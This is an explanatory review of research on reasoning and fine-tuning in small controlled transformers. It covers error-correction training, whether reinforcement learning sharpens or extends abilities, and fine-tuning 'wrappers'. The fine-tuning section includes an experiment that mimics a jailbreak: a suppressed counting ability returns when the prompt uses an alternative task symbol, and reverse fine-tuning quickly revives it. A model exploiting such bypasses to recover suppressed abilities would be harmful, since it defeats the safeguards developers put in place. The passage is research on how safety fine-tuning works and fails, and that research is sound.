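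The probes suggest a reason. The researchers measured how well the probe at each layer could identify needed quantities at different distances from the question, counting distance as the number of links between them in the dependency graph. The probe could identify nearby quantities from early layers, but distant ones only from later layers. The network seems to trace the graph backwards from the question, a few links per layer, until it has found all the quantities it needs.

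This conflicts with the common view, based on the loss of models trained on web text, that a model's shape hardly matters compared with its total size. The researchers respond that web text contains so little mathematics that the average loss would hide the effect. They also caution that a single layer may be able to follow more than one link, and that a model would need fewer layers if its training solutions wrote out the backward search ("to find X, I first need Y"), because it would no longer have to do that search silently.

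Davis thinks the qualifications make the result irrelevant to large language models. They certainly make it less relevant to current reasoning models, which write out much of their planning. The result could still matter for a model that must answer directly, but it is untested at scale. Researchers could test it by trading depth for width in a large pretraining run, then scoring the models on long problems without letting them plan in writing. Allen-Zhu went on to use similar tasks to compare architectures, which a later section covers.

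### Training on mistakes and their corrections

The most common mistake in these experiments is starting to compute a quantity before having the values it depends on. Each step begins by naming the quantity it will compute. In the backpack example, the model might name the total before it has computed the number of either kind of backpack. It can't delete what it has written, so the solution fails.

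In Part 2.2, Allen-Zhu, Li and their co-authors found that the model's internal states often show a mistake right after the model makes it. Once the model has written the name of the wrong quantity, about 60% of the time the probe for "can be computed next" indicates that the quantity can't be. They call this "regret". Whenever the probe detected an error, their program deleted the last sentence and let the model try again, up to 10 times per problem. Errors were easy to detect, with the probe 99% accurate overall, but random retries rarely fixed them. On problems with 23 operations, accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%. Beam search, which keeps several partial solutions and continues the most probable ones, did no better, even with 32 partial solutions.

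To put mistakes in the training text, the generator inserts a wrong quantity at the start of each solution step with probability r, followed by a special token that means "go back". After each wrong start it draws again, so a step has at least two wrong starts with probability r², at least three with probability r³, and so on. The average number of wrong starts per step is r + r² + r³ + … = r/(1 − r), which is one when r = 0.5.

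All models in the next table were trained on the same number of tokens. The mistakes use some of those tokens, so models with a higher r saw fewer problems.

| Probability of an inserted mistake (r) | Wrong starts per step | 23 operations (trained on up to 15) | 32 operations (trained on up to 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 77.7% | 84.0% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 83.9% | 86.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 90.6% | 87.2% |
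| 0.2 | 0.25 | 91.6% | 91.7% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 93.6% | 93.9% |

The model improves by reading many errors, even though next-token prediction also teaches it to write them. It rarely writes them because the errors are spread over many options. Suppose two quantities are ready to compute at some step, eight are not, and the error rate r is 0.5. Each right choice then has a probability of about 25% and each wrong one about 6%, so a model that picks the most probable option still picks a right one. Models trained with r = 0.2 went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, and their solutions were as short as before. Excluding the mistakes from the loss, so that the model would learn only to correct them, made little difference.

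Outside the laboratory, nobody has a program that generates ideal errors for training data. The researchers therefore tried inserting the name of a randomly chosen later step from the same solution as if it were an error, which requires no understanding of the problem. According to Allen-Zhu and Li's conference slide, this raised accuracy from 78% to 91%. Inserting these errors too often hurt performance. With r = 0.5, accuracy on the 23-operation problems fell to 61%, probably because some of the "errors" were valid next steps.

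### Is it too late after pretraining?

The researchers then took a model pretrained on error-free solutions and fine-tuned it on the text with mistakes and corrections. They tried LoRA corrections of many sizes, leaving the pretrained weights frozen. These are the scores with r = 0.2 on problems with 23 operations:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pretraining without mistakes | 77.7% |
| The same, then LoRA with the smallest correction | 63.3% |
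| The same, then LoRA with the largest correction | 78.8% |
| The same, then fine-tuning of all weights on as many tokens as in pretraining | 88.3% |
| Pretraining with mistakes from the start | 91.6% |

LoRA failed even with an amount of data comparable to pretraining. Fine-tuning all the weights worked, but took as much compute as pretraining again. The researchers therefore discourage using fine-tuning to teach error correction at all, and write on the slide that developers "must pretrain a model with mistakes". Their table supports a narrower conclusion, that a small update to the weights of a model that has never seen a mistake doesn't teach it to recover from one.

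Allen-Zhu's more recent advice, in Part 4.2, is milder. He says a skill missing after pretraining *can* be hard to add, and recommends including reasoning examples early in pretraining. He bases this on two-hop questions about a short text, not on self-correction. Even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, his transformers reached only about 50% accuracy on the shortest of these questions, where guessing gives 33%.

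Results from real models soon challenged the strong advice. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it had trained a large base model, DeepSeek-V3, with reinforcement learning alone, rewarding correct answers and the right output format. The model received no worked examples of error correction in this stage. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from about 16% to over 70%, and during training it began to stop, reconsider and start again in the middle of solutions.

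*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) later got strong results on competition mathematics with even less data, fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on only 1,000 questions with long reasoning traces. The most direct challenge is *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Dacheng Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which used 17,000 traces to teach a Qwen model of the same size to reflect and backtrack. The model's AIME 2024 score rose by 40 points to about 57%. LoRA worked about as well as fine-tuning all the weights. Traces with wrong answers were nearly as useful as correct ones, but shuffling the steps hurt performance substantially.

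These models differ from the laboratory ones in their training data. Allen-Zhu, Li and their co-authors supposed that web text rarely contains an error followed immediately by its correction, because writers delete their mistakes before publishing. That is true of textbooks and articles, but less so of forum threads and lesson transcripts, and a trillion tokens can include many examples of something rare. Qwen's developers also haven't published their training data, so it may contain generated reasoning of this kind.

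In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested how much the starting model matters. They gave two 3-billion-parameter base models, one Qwen and one Llama, the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, an arithmetic game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen already tended to check its work, backtrack, set subgoals and reason backwards from the target, while Llama mostly didn't.

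They then fine-tuned Llama on example solutions that displayed these habits, and the same reinforcement learning brought it up to Qwen's level or beyond. Examples with wrong answers worked as well, provided they showed the habits. The researchers also found that backtracking and checking were uncommon in mathematical web text. When they continued Llama's pretraining on web documents selected for these habits, it again improved as fast as Qwen.

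Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *There May Not Be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* that several base models, including Qwen's, produced self-reflective phrases before any reinforcement learning, while Llama 3 models rarely did. Much of this reflection was superficial and didn't lead to a better answer.

The most likely explanation is that web pretraining, and in some cases undisclosed synthetic data, had already given these models a weak tendency to correct themselves, which later training strengthened. The evidence isn't conclusive, because nobody seems to have removed corrections from a large corpus and repeated the experiment. But the explanation fits a small-scale result in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025), discussed in the next section. In that paper's models, reinforcement learning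 extended reasoning skills to a new setting only if pretraining had included a little text from that setting, about 1%.

Reasoning models also correct themselves differently. The laboratory model has to abandon a step after a few words and pick a better one without writing any reasoning in between. A reasoning model can write several paragraphs about what went wrong, so much of the correction becomes ordinary written reasoning. This may be easier to teach late in training, which would explain part of the difference even if web text contained no corrections.

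The claim that light fine-tuning can't teach self-correction is contradicted for models pretrained on the web. The original result concerns models that have never seen a correction, and it is untested on large models because none fits that description. The benefit of adding mistakes during pretraining is also untested in its original form. Gandhi and colleagues come closest, but they measured how much their enriched pretraining text helped later reinforcement learning, in one game and with models of 3 billion parameters.

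## What reinforcement learning adds to what pretraining taught

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning greatly raised its base model's score on AIME 2024. Because that score counts single attempts, the training may have given the model new abilities, or it may have only made the model reliably produce answers that it used to find one time in fifty. Researchers call a gain in reliability alone "sharpening". The difference matters when testing models for dangerous abilities, because if reinforcement learning only sharpens, sampling a base model many times would show roughly the most that later training could get out of it.

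Two studies from 2025 disagree about whether reinforcement learning extends what a model can do, as Zhang and colleagues summarize them. Yang Yue and co-authors, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found that trained models beat their base models when each gets one attempt at a problem, but the lead shrinks when each gets up to 128. They concluded that the base model limits what the trained model can do. *ProRL*, by Mingjie Liu and co-authors, reports that prolonged reinforcement learning does extend a model's abilities, with gains on generated reasoning puzzles that the base models handled badly.

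### What pass@k measures

The dispute turns on pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a single answer is right with probability p and the samples are independent, the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each sample has a p = 2% chance of being correct, pass@128 is 1 − 0.98¹²⁸, or about 92%. If training raises p from 2% to 60%, pass@1 goes up by 58 points and pass@128 by less than 8, which is the pattern of sharpening.

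Training can even lower pass@128 while it improves pass@1. Suppose a model solves each of two test problems in 2% of attempts, and training raises the first to 60% but drops the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 2% to 30%, but average pass@128 falls from 92% to 50%, because the model now never solves the second problem, which it used to solve occasionally.

The choice of 128 samples is arbitrary, and the dispute depends on it more than either side's conclusion suggests. If the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, its pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts succeeds, is about 1%. If training raised the success rate to 50%, researchers using pass@128 would record a new ability, while researchers who sampled a million answers would record sharpening. Rare successes may also partly explain why long training runs look better than short ones, since a longer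 run gives the model more chances to find one and learn from it.

### A pipeline in which every stage is known

Zhang and colleagues suspected that both sides were right about different problems. To test this on models whose training data they knew, they trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on word problems from a dependency-graph generator like the one in the previous section. They pretrained the models on 10 billion tokens of problems set in a zoo, a school or a film festival. The problems had 2 to 10 operations, and half of them had 8 to 10.

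For reinforcement learning they used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method from the 2024 DeepSeekMath paper. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, six in these experiments, and a checker gives each answer a reward r. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

If one of the six answers is right, it gets an advantage of about +2.2 and each wrong answer gets about −0.4. If all six are right or all six are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. How often a group contains both right and wrong answers depends on p.

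| Chance that one answer is right | pass@128 | Chance that a group of six contains both right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 12% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 92% | 11% |
| 50% | 100% | 97% |
| 99% | 100% | 6% |

Zhang and colleagues ran GRPO separately on four sets of about 200,000 problems each, requiring 7 to 10, 9 to 12, 11 to 14, and 17 to 20 operations. They then tested every model on problems with 2 to 10 operations, which pretraining had covered; 11 to 14, which the base model sometimes solved in 128 attempts; and 15 to 20, which it almost never solved.

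A program scored each solution by parsing it into steps and comparing them with the true graph. A solution passed only if it contained every required step, each of those steps used the right earlier quantities and had the right value, and the final answer was correct. A correct answer reached through bad reasoning therefore counted as a failure.

On the covered problems, reinforcement learning clearly raised pass@1 but left pass@128 unchanged, whichever difficulty band it trained on. On both groups of harder problems, training on the band with 11 to 14 operations always raised pass@128, by as much as 42 points. Consistent with the table above, training rewards rose in the bands with 9 to 12 and 11 to 14 operations and stayed flat in the easiest and hardest bands.

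Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities only when pretraining has left room for improvement and the training problems lie at the model's "edge of competence", difficult but not out of reach. This would explain why Yue and co-authors saw sharpening in mathematics and coding, which pretraining covers heavily, while *ProRL* reported new abilities on puzzles unfamiliar to the model.

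The result for covered problems is weaker than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues designed pretraining so that pass@128 on those problems would already be close to 100%, and no training method could have raised it much. The experiment is informative about the harder problems, where the base model had failed and had room to improve.

The size of the gain from reinforcement learning is a poor guide to the quality of the final model. In a related experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of harder problems in pretraining and then applied the same reinforcement learning. The gain on the hardest test problems was largest, at more than 22 points of pass@128, when harder problems made up about 20% of pretraining. As that share rose further, the gain shrank, but the final models kept improving.

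### One percent of a new context

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning can transfer reasoning skills to an unfamiliar context. The pretraining data contained problems of 2 to 20 operations in a familiar context, such as a zoo, plus a small share of the simplest two-operation problems in a rare context. Reinforcement learning then used both contexts equally at every difficulty.

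When the rare context made up none or 0.1% of pretraining, the models did not learn to reason in it. With 1%, reinforcement learning transferred the skill to that context, even for problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. Since the models had seen only two-operation problems in that context, they had to combine its vocabulary with reasoning learned elsewhere. Their solutions to easier problems mostly copied structures from the familiar context, while their solutions to harder ones more often used new structures.

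The 1% figure depends on which problems pretraining includes. In another experiment, 0.1% was enough when the examples covered the full range of difficulty, and the skill then transferred even when reinforcement learning included no problems from the rare context. When pretraining included 1% from the rare context but only two-operation problems, reinforcement learning also had to include that context. Almost nothing transferred when the rare context made up 1% or less of the reinforcement learning data, but at 10%, pass@128 rose by more than 76 points.

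It is also unclear whether the share or the absolute amount matters, because every model had the same 10 billion pretraining tokens. One percent of that is 100 million tokens. In Olmo 3's corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens, one percent would be 59 billion, and 100 million would be less than 0.002%. If only the absolute amount matters, the web already contains enough text on many rare subjects. The threshold is untested at that scale, although it fits the results of Gandhi and colleagues, whose Llama model responded better to reinforcement learning after continued pretraining on documents that showed good reasoning habits.

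### Mid-training and rewards for correct steps

Zhang and colleagues' mid-training data consisted mostly of problems with 11 to 14 operations and their solutions. To compare this stage fairly with reinforcement learning, they converted both to the same unit of computation. Training on a token costs about 6 operations per parameter. In reinforcement learning a token costs about 10, of which 2 are for writing it, 2 for comparing it with a reference copy of the model and 6 for the update. So N problems with r answers of length L each cost as much as

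T = (10/6) × N × r × L

tokens of mid-training. By this formula, reinforcement learning on 102,400 problems costs the same as mid-training on 2.1 billion tokens.

"On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models" compared five ways of dividing a fixed training budget, from mid-training alone to reinforcement learning alone. On problems with 11 to 14 operations, 80% mid-training and 20% reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, 20% mid-training and 80% reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1, and combining the two beat reinforcement learning alone by up to 10.8 points. But with budgets of 8.4 billion tokens or more, reinforcement learning alone had the best pass@128 on the hardest problems, so mid-training seems to save computation that a long enough run of reinforcement learning would otherwise use for exploration.

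They also changed what the reward measures. An ordinary reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so a model can earn it with faulty reasoning. They added a second score for the share of correct steps:

R = α × R_answer + (1 − α) × R_steps.

With α = 0.2, a solution with the right answer but only 80% of its steps correct earns 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84. A stricter version gives no reward unless every step is correct. Rewarding correct steps raised pass@1 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by 4 to 5 points, and the strict version did well too. Some of this gain was expected, because the test also requires every step to be correct, so the new reward trained the model on what the test measures. The method also needs a reliable way to check individual steps. In the laboratory, the generator provides one automatically, but a model that grades reasoning in ordinary mathematics makes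 mistakes that the trained model could learn to exploit. The gain from rewarding steps has not been tested at scale under conditions like these.

### The same questions in a model trained on real text

Some of the best evidence on sharpening in a model trained on ordinary text comes from RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*. They applied GRPO to Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a post-trained 3-billion-parameter model, either directly or after fine-tuning it on several of its own solutions to each question. They measured pass@64 on six mathematics benchmarks.

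To get varied solutions, they took problem-solving methods from George Pólya's book *How to Solve It*, such as working backwards or introducing an auxiliary quantity. They prompted the model 128 times for each combination of question and method, discarded the wrong answers, and kept the solution that a separate model scored highest for following the method. The questions came from GSM8K and were far easier than most of the test problems.

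| pass@64 | Starting model | After reinforcement learning alone | After varied mid-training, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 87.8% | 83.4% | 86.3% |
| AMC 2023 | 83.5% | 78.2% | 84.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.8% | 16.9% | 23.3% |
| Average of six benchmarks | 46.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% |

(The last column uses 16 solutions per question for the average and 64 for MATH-500.)

Reinforcement learning alone lowered average pass@64, as in the example of the two problems above. The starting model failed on more than half of the problems even with 64 attempts, so a ceiling can't explain the lack of improvement. Pass@64 did rise on AIME 2025, from 12.8% to 16.9%, but that benchmark has only 30 problems, so the gain is about one more problem solved.

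Most of the gain in the last column, which shows mid-training followed by reinforcement learning, was there before reinforcement learning began. With 16 solutions per question, the mid-trained model already had an average pass@64 of 47.7%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 48.1%. With 64 solutions, reinforcement learning lowered it from 48.2% to 47.6%. So mid-training widened the range of problems the model could solve, and reinforcement learning barely changed that range.

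RRV and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why variety might help. If the model gives one next token almost all the probability, 1 − ε, a single update changes that probability by an amount proportional to ε². If N tokens are about equally likely, the change is proportional to (1/N)(1 − 1/N). With ε = 0.01 and N = 4, the two factors are 0.0001 and about 0.19. Rewards therefore have little effect on how a model begins a solution if it has settled on one way, but they can shift a model that knows several ways from one to another. When an update lowers the probability of one approach, most of the lost probability goes to the others.

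Their check on this idea is suggestive but small. They had another language model label the problem-solving methods in one solution to each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. Before reinforcement learning, 7 solutions (23.3%) combined several methods, and afterwards 17 (56.7%) did. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that kept the number of training examples at 7,408. After reinforcement learning, results were about 7% better in relative terms when those examples were 16 solutions to each of 463 questions than when they were one solution to each of 7,408 questions.

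They found that models mid-trained on varied solutions with wrong answers did worse after reinforcement learning than models with no mid-training, on all six benchmarks. This conflicts with earlier experiments by Gandhi and colleagues, in which examples with wrong answers were as useful as correct ones. The difference may arise because Gandhi and colleagues were teaching habits such as checking and backtracking, which an example can show even if its final answer is wrong. A method such as working backwards is harder to learn from an example in which it fails.

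Experiments on models trained on real text partly confirm the laboratory finding that reinforcement learning sharpens what pretraining has covered. Results from Yue et al. and RRV et al. support it, but the finding depends on how well pretraining covered the test problems, and nobody can measure that for these models.

Zhang and colleagues suggest training at the edge of competence, by choosing problems that the model fails at pass@1 but solves at pass@k and repeating the selection as the model improves. To test this on a model pretrained on web text, researchers would sort a large set of problems by how often the starting model solves them, run the same reinforcement learning on the easy, borderline and out-of-reach groups, and compare pass@128 on new problems. RRV and colleagues' main experiments don't make that comparison, and Zhang and colleagues made it only with generated problems,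 so on this evidence the advice is untested in real training.

The selection would also take a lot of compute. Sampling 128 answers to each of 200,000 problems would produce 25.6 million answers, about twenty times as many as the reinforcement learning requires with groups of six. A developer would probably use a smaller k, which would miss some of the rare successes that make a problem worth including.

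### When reasoning data should enter training

If reinforcement learning depends on what the model already knows, it matters when the model learns it. In Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu advises supplying reasoning examples early, and says even simple two-hop examples should appear well before the first trillion tokens. He argues that the model's internal states would then start preparing for reasoning while it acquires knowledge, instead of needing to be reshaped afterwards.

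His own runs don't test this. He trained all 64 models on the same kind of filtered and rewritten web text, and measured them before any mid-training, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Their near-chance two-hop scores show that a trillion tokens of good web text doesn't reliably teach the skill, but they don't show that early examples would teach it better than late ones.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, come closer to a test, because they vary when the model sees its mid-training data. They start from the idea that reinforcement learning can use the same loss as pretraining. In their variant, MaxRL, training ignores the wrong answers and treats the correct ones as ordinary text to imitate. If 2 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets a weight of 8, so a problem the model rarely solves counts as much as one it usually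 solves. A single batch can then mix web text, worked solutions and the model's own answers in any proportion.

One controlled experiment trained 124-million-parameter models on 20 billion tokens of pretraining text and a 510-million-token collection of worked solutions to reasoning puzzles. One group followed the usual order of pretraining, then one to four passes through the solutions, then reinforcement learning. The other group trained on the solutions during the last 8,147 pretraining updates, where they made up 3% to 33% of the tokens, and in most runs trained on more of the solutions during reinforcement learning.

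After reinforcement learning, the best mixed models were more accurate than the best staged models, both on the puzzles used in that training and on larger ones that no model had trained on. Before reinforcement learning, however, the staged reference model was more accurate than every mixed model on puzzles of familiar size. A developer who chose a recipe by its score right after mid-training would therefore have picked the one that did worse after reinforcement learning.

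Mixing also preserved what the models had learned in pretraining. The mixed models did about as well on general benchmarks as a model that had only been pretrained, while even the staged model that forgot least did noticeably worse. But mixing's advantage in reasoning depended on the computation budget. Staged training was more accurate at intermediate budgets, and on puzzles of familiar sizes it also tended to solve more within 16 attempts for the same computation.

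This supports overlapping the stages, but it is a weak test of Allen-Zhu's advice because none of the mixed models was trained on reasoning examples early in pretraining. The solutions were added only in about the last fifth, so the experiment compares adding them late in pretraining with adding them afterward.

Song and colleagues also tested a more realistic model, with 760 million parameters, that had already been through pretraining and mid-training. During reinforcement learning on mathematics, they added up to 5% of a mid-training mixture of web text, mathematics, code and reasoning traces. Accuracy in mathematics declined very slightly as the share grew, but the largest shares gave the highest coverage, meaning the share of problems solved in several attempts. The models also forgot less of their mid-training data. Coding accuracy fell, but after all the models had the same reinforcement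 learning on code, the mixed ones were more accurate than the staged one.

With 2% of mid-training data in the mix, MaxRL gave better coverage in mathematics, while REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning method that gives more weight to problems the model already solves often, gave better accuracy. How much a model sharpens therefore depends partly on its pretraining and partly on how the developer weights its successes.

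Zhang and colleagues cite two studies of larger models that address when to supply reasoning data. *OctoThinker*, by Zengzhi Wang and co-authors (2025), found that Llama models mid-trained on structured reasoning data responded to reinforcement learning about as well as stronger Qwen base models. *Front-Loading Reasoning*, by Akter and co-authors (2025), argues that supplying reasoning data earlier gives later stages more to amplify. These studies partly confirm the laboratory finding that mid-training prepares a model for reinforcement learning. Allen-Zhu's narrower claim, that the examples should come early in pretraining and not in mid-training, has less support. The *OctoThinker* result counts somewhat against it, because the Llama models caught up with the Qwen models using reasoning data they received only after pretraining.

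## Fine-tuning wrappers in small models with known abilities

Developers use fine-tuning to suppress unwanted abilities as well as to add useful ones. When a fine-tuned model stops doing something, it may have lost the ability, or it may have learned to give different output while the ability stays in its weights. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tried to tell these cases apart in small models whose abilities they knew exactly. They concluded that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and usually adds a wrapper, a small, localized change that alters the model's output.

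### Two kinds of model with known abilities

The first kind of model comes from a compiler instead of from training. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes how to turn a short program into the weights of a transformer. The program is written in RASP, a language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. An operation that changes each token's value separately becomes a feed-forward layer, and an operation that gathers values from other positions becomes an attention layer. One example program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are x. A feed-forward layer writes 1 at every x and 0 elsewhere, and an attention layer then averages these numbers up to each position. At the end of the string x, a, c, x, the result is one half.

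Jain and colleagues compiled a program that counts how often the letter a occurs in a string into a network, so they knew in advance which attention pattern did the counting. Lindner and colleagues caution that compiled models are not necessarily realistic, though training could in principle find such weights. Most of the compiled network's weights are zero, which made fine-tuning so unstable that Jain and colleagues first had to add a little random noise to them.

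The second kind of model is a transformer that learns its abilities by training on strings from a probabilistic context-free grammar, which is a grammar like those of Part 1 with a probability for each rule. Here is a small one:

- S → A B (50%) or B A (50%)
- A → C C (50%) or C b (50%)
- B → b C (50%) or a c (50%)
- C → a b (50%) or c a (50%)

Starting from S, the program might choose A B, then C b for A and b C for B, which gives C b b C. If it then picks c a for the first C and a b for the second, the string is c a b b a b. Each of the five choices has a probability of one half, so the program produces this string 1 time in 32.

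Jain and colleagues adapted their grammar from Allen-Zhu and Li and cut 250-letter samples from its strings. They pretrained transformers with about 3 million parameters for up to 200,000 steps on five tasks, which included counting a letter in the last 40 positions and locating its sixth occurrence. Each training example consisted of symbols for the task and the letter, then the string, then the answer. They controlled how well a model could count the letter b before fine-tuning by varying how often b was the letter to count in the counting examples.

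### What counts as an ability

They define an ability in a way that does not depend on the model's final answer. Every input x has two parts, one that identifies the task and one, d, that holds the data. Let f(d) be the right answer. A model M with L layers has the ability if, for every input that calls for it, there is a layer l ≤ L such that

Read_l(M(x)) = f(d),

where Read_l is a linear layer, trained on pretraining data, that predicts the answer from the hidden states at layer l. An ability also belongs to a particular range of inputs. An 8-bit adder can add, but only numbers that fit into 8 bits.

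A second definition describes how relevant an existing ability is to a new task. Suppose that fine-tuning on a much smaller dataset can turn f(d) into g(f(d)), and that the result is correct on every fine-tuning example. The old ability is strongly relevant if g(f(d)) is also correct on the wider range of inputs those examples represent, and weakly relevant if it is correct only on the examples. Jain and colleagues illustrate this with the task of continuing a film review in the same spirit. Recognizing the reviewer's sentiment is strongly relevant, while spotting negative words is only weakly relevant because it fails on a favourable review that begins "The movie was definitely not bad".

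Jain and colleagues call the function g a wrapper when the old ability is weakly relevant and they can trace g to particular components, often in the later half of the network.

### Counting a second letter

In their main experiment, a model that can count a's is fine-tuned to count b's. Some or all of the fine-tuning strings are built so that the number of b's equals the number of a's plus a constant q. If q = 2, such a string might have one a and three b's, or four a's and six b's, and a model can get every one right by counting the a's and adding 2. But given a string with three a's and one b, a model that does this answers 5 instead of 1. The ability to count a's is therefore only weakly relevant to counting b's.

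Jain and colleagues used q = 1 for the trained models, so the string c a b b a b, with two a's and three b's, would fit the pattern. They fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps at several learning rates, which set how far each step moves the parameters. The table shows results at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. In pretraining, the rate peaked at 10⁻³.

| Pretraining questions about b | Rigged fine-tuning strings | Counts b, rigged strings | Counts b, other strings | Counts a, other strings |
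|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | none | 79.7% | 99.8% | 10.2% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 99.7% | 85.7% | 6.6% |
| 0.1% | all | 100% | 0% | 17.5% |
| 30% | none | 95.4% | 100% | 97.5% |
| 30% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 87.4% |
| 30% | all | 100% | 19.6% | 41.2% |

Before fine-tuning, the model that had rarely practised counting b's counted a's perfectly and b's correctly 27.1% of the time. After training only on rigged strings, it was right on all rigged strings and wrong on all others, as expected if it counted the a's and added one. The result was similar when the task was to locate a letter's sixth occurrence, with 100% accuracy on rigged strings and 3.7% on the rest.

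The other model could already count b's correctly 99.9% of the time. Jain and colleagues emphasize that such a model avoids the shortcut as long as some fine-tuning strings break the pattern, and the fifth row supports this. When every fine-tuning string followed the pattern, however, the model's accuracy on strings that broke it fell to 19.6%, even though its original method already gave the right answers.

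The first row also goes against the broad conclusion that fine-tuning rarely changes abilities. On unrigged strings, fine-tuning raised the model with little practice from 27.1% to 99.8% accuracy at counting *b*, which it could hardly do before. After fine-tuning, the model rarely answered questions about *a* correctly anymore.

### Finding the wrapper inside the network

Jain and colleagues first tried to remove the wrapper by pruning, or setting some weights to zero. If L is the loss on counting a, setting a weight w to zero changes L by roughly −w × ∂L/∂w. They therefore ranked the weights by w × ∂L/∂w and deleted the top-ranked ones in one go, without further training. In the trained models they deleted whole neurons, meaning rows of the weight matrices.

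For the models with little practice on b, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a, and accuracy on b fell correspondingly. The effect was clearest after fine-tuning at low learning rates. In the compiled counter, deleting a single weight raised accuracy on a by over 60%, but only if the fine-tuning strings had been rigged. The pruned model still gave a range of answers, so its accuracy did not come from repeating a common number.

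This is their most persuasive test. Deleting a handful of neurons can hardly create a method of counting, so the method must have been there already. But the researchers needed correct answers for counting a's to decide which neurons to delete, so they could recover the ability only because they knew what it was.

They also trained a linear probe on the output of each transformer block. In most settings the probe could recover the number of a's about as well as in the original model. Its accuracy dropped when they fine-tuned a model with little practice on b at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, and dropped further at 10⁻⁴.

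For the compiled counter, they could check the attention pattern directly. In the original, every token attends only to a. After fine-tuning on fully rigged strings at a learning rate of 10⁻³ or 10⁻², the model still attended to a and hardly to b. It counted b correctly on 94% to 98% of rigged strings but on about 2% or fewer of the others. With unrigged strings, the rate of 10⁻³ was too low for the model to learn the task, and it reached only 27.2%. At 10⁻² it began to attend to b as well and reached 98.8%. (Learning rates for the compiled and trained models are not comparable, because the two used different training algorithms.)

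Another experiment imitates a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it not to do. Three symbols all meant "count". In pretraining, the first appeared with a, b and c, while the other two appeared only with a. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to count b, using only the first symbol. When they asked it to count a with that symbol, it failed. With either of the other symbols it counted a perfectly, if pretraining had included enough questions about b. Even when the prompt used the first symbol, a probe could recover the number of a's from the middle layers.

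### Reverse fine-tuning

Reverse fine-tuning trains the fine-tuned model again on its original task. Jain and colleagues call the quick return of an ability "revival", and argue that if a few training steps bring the ability back, fine-tuning never meaningfully changed it. Because any model might quickly learn to count a, they used a control model that had learned to count b but never a.

| Model before training on a | Steps until it counted a well |
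|---|---|
| Had counted a, with 10% or 30% of its pretraining questions about b | 100 to 1,000 |
| Had counted a, with 0.1% of its pretraining questions about b | about 3,000 |
| Had never counted a | 4,500, and only at the higher learning rate |

The first two models relearned the task even at a very small learning rate. But 3,000 steps is only a third fewer than the control needed. At the fine-tuning batch size of 96, it amounts to 288,000 strings, which hardly fits the abstract's description of "only a few gradient steps". The control is also demanding, because a model that can count b already has much of what it needs to count a.

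Jain and colleagues then tried to remove the ability by training the model to give the number of b's when prompted for the number of a's. Reverse fine-tuning restored the right answers about as quickly as before, and faster than the control or a model trained from scratch learned them. Probes could still recover the number of a's. The conclusions also held when pretraining data made up 0.1% to 50% of the fine-tuning data.

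### When fine-tuning did damage an ability

At a learning rate of 10⁻¹, however, the compiled counter lost its ability to count a when at least some of the fine-tuning strings were not rigged. It learned to count b perfectly on all strings, and reverse fine-tuning at smaller rates did not restore its ability to count a. When every string was rigged, the model kept attending to a even at 10⁻¹.

Another compiled model finds the fifth-largest letter in a list. Its first block sorts the letters and its third block reads off the one in fifth place. To find a letter of another rank, the model needs to change only the reading step. After fine-tuning on unrigged lists at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, it changed only that step and was right 91.1% of the time. At 10⁻³ and 10⁻², fine-tuning disrupted the sorting step, and the model was right only 28.5% and 52.6% of the time. At 10⁻¹, accuracy rose to 99.3%,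 presumably because the model had learned a new method.

Jain and colleagues limit their claim to fine-tuning at learning rates well below those of pretraining, usually 10 to 1,000 times lower, which they say is common in practice. This limit matters because fine-tuning did break abilities in some of their experiments, and the learning rate at which that happens depends on the model and the ability. A developer who wants to delete an ability can also train harder than usual.

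### Removing twists from stories

The last experiment uses English text. TinyStories is a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the version used here comes with instructions that list each story's features, such as dialogue, foreshadowing or a twist. Jain and colleagues pretrained models with 91 million parameters on it and then tried to remove the ability to write twists in three ways:

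- Filtering fine-tunes the model only on stories without twists.
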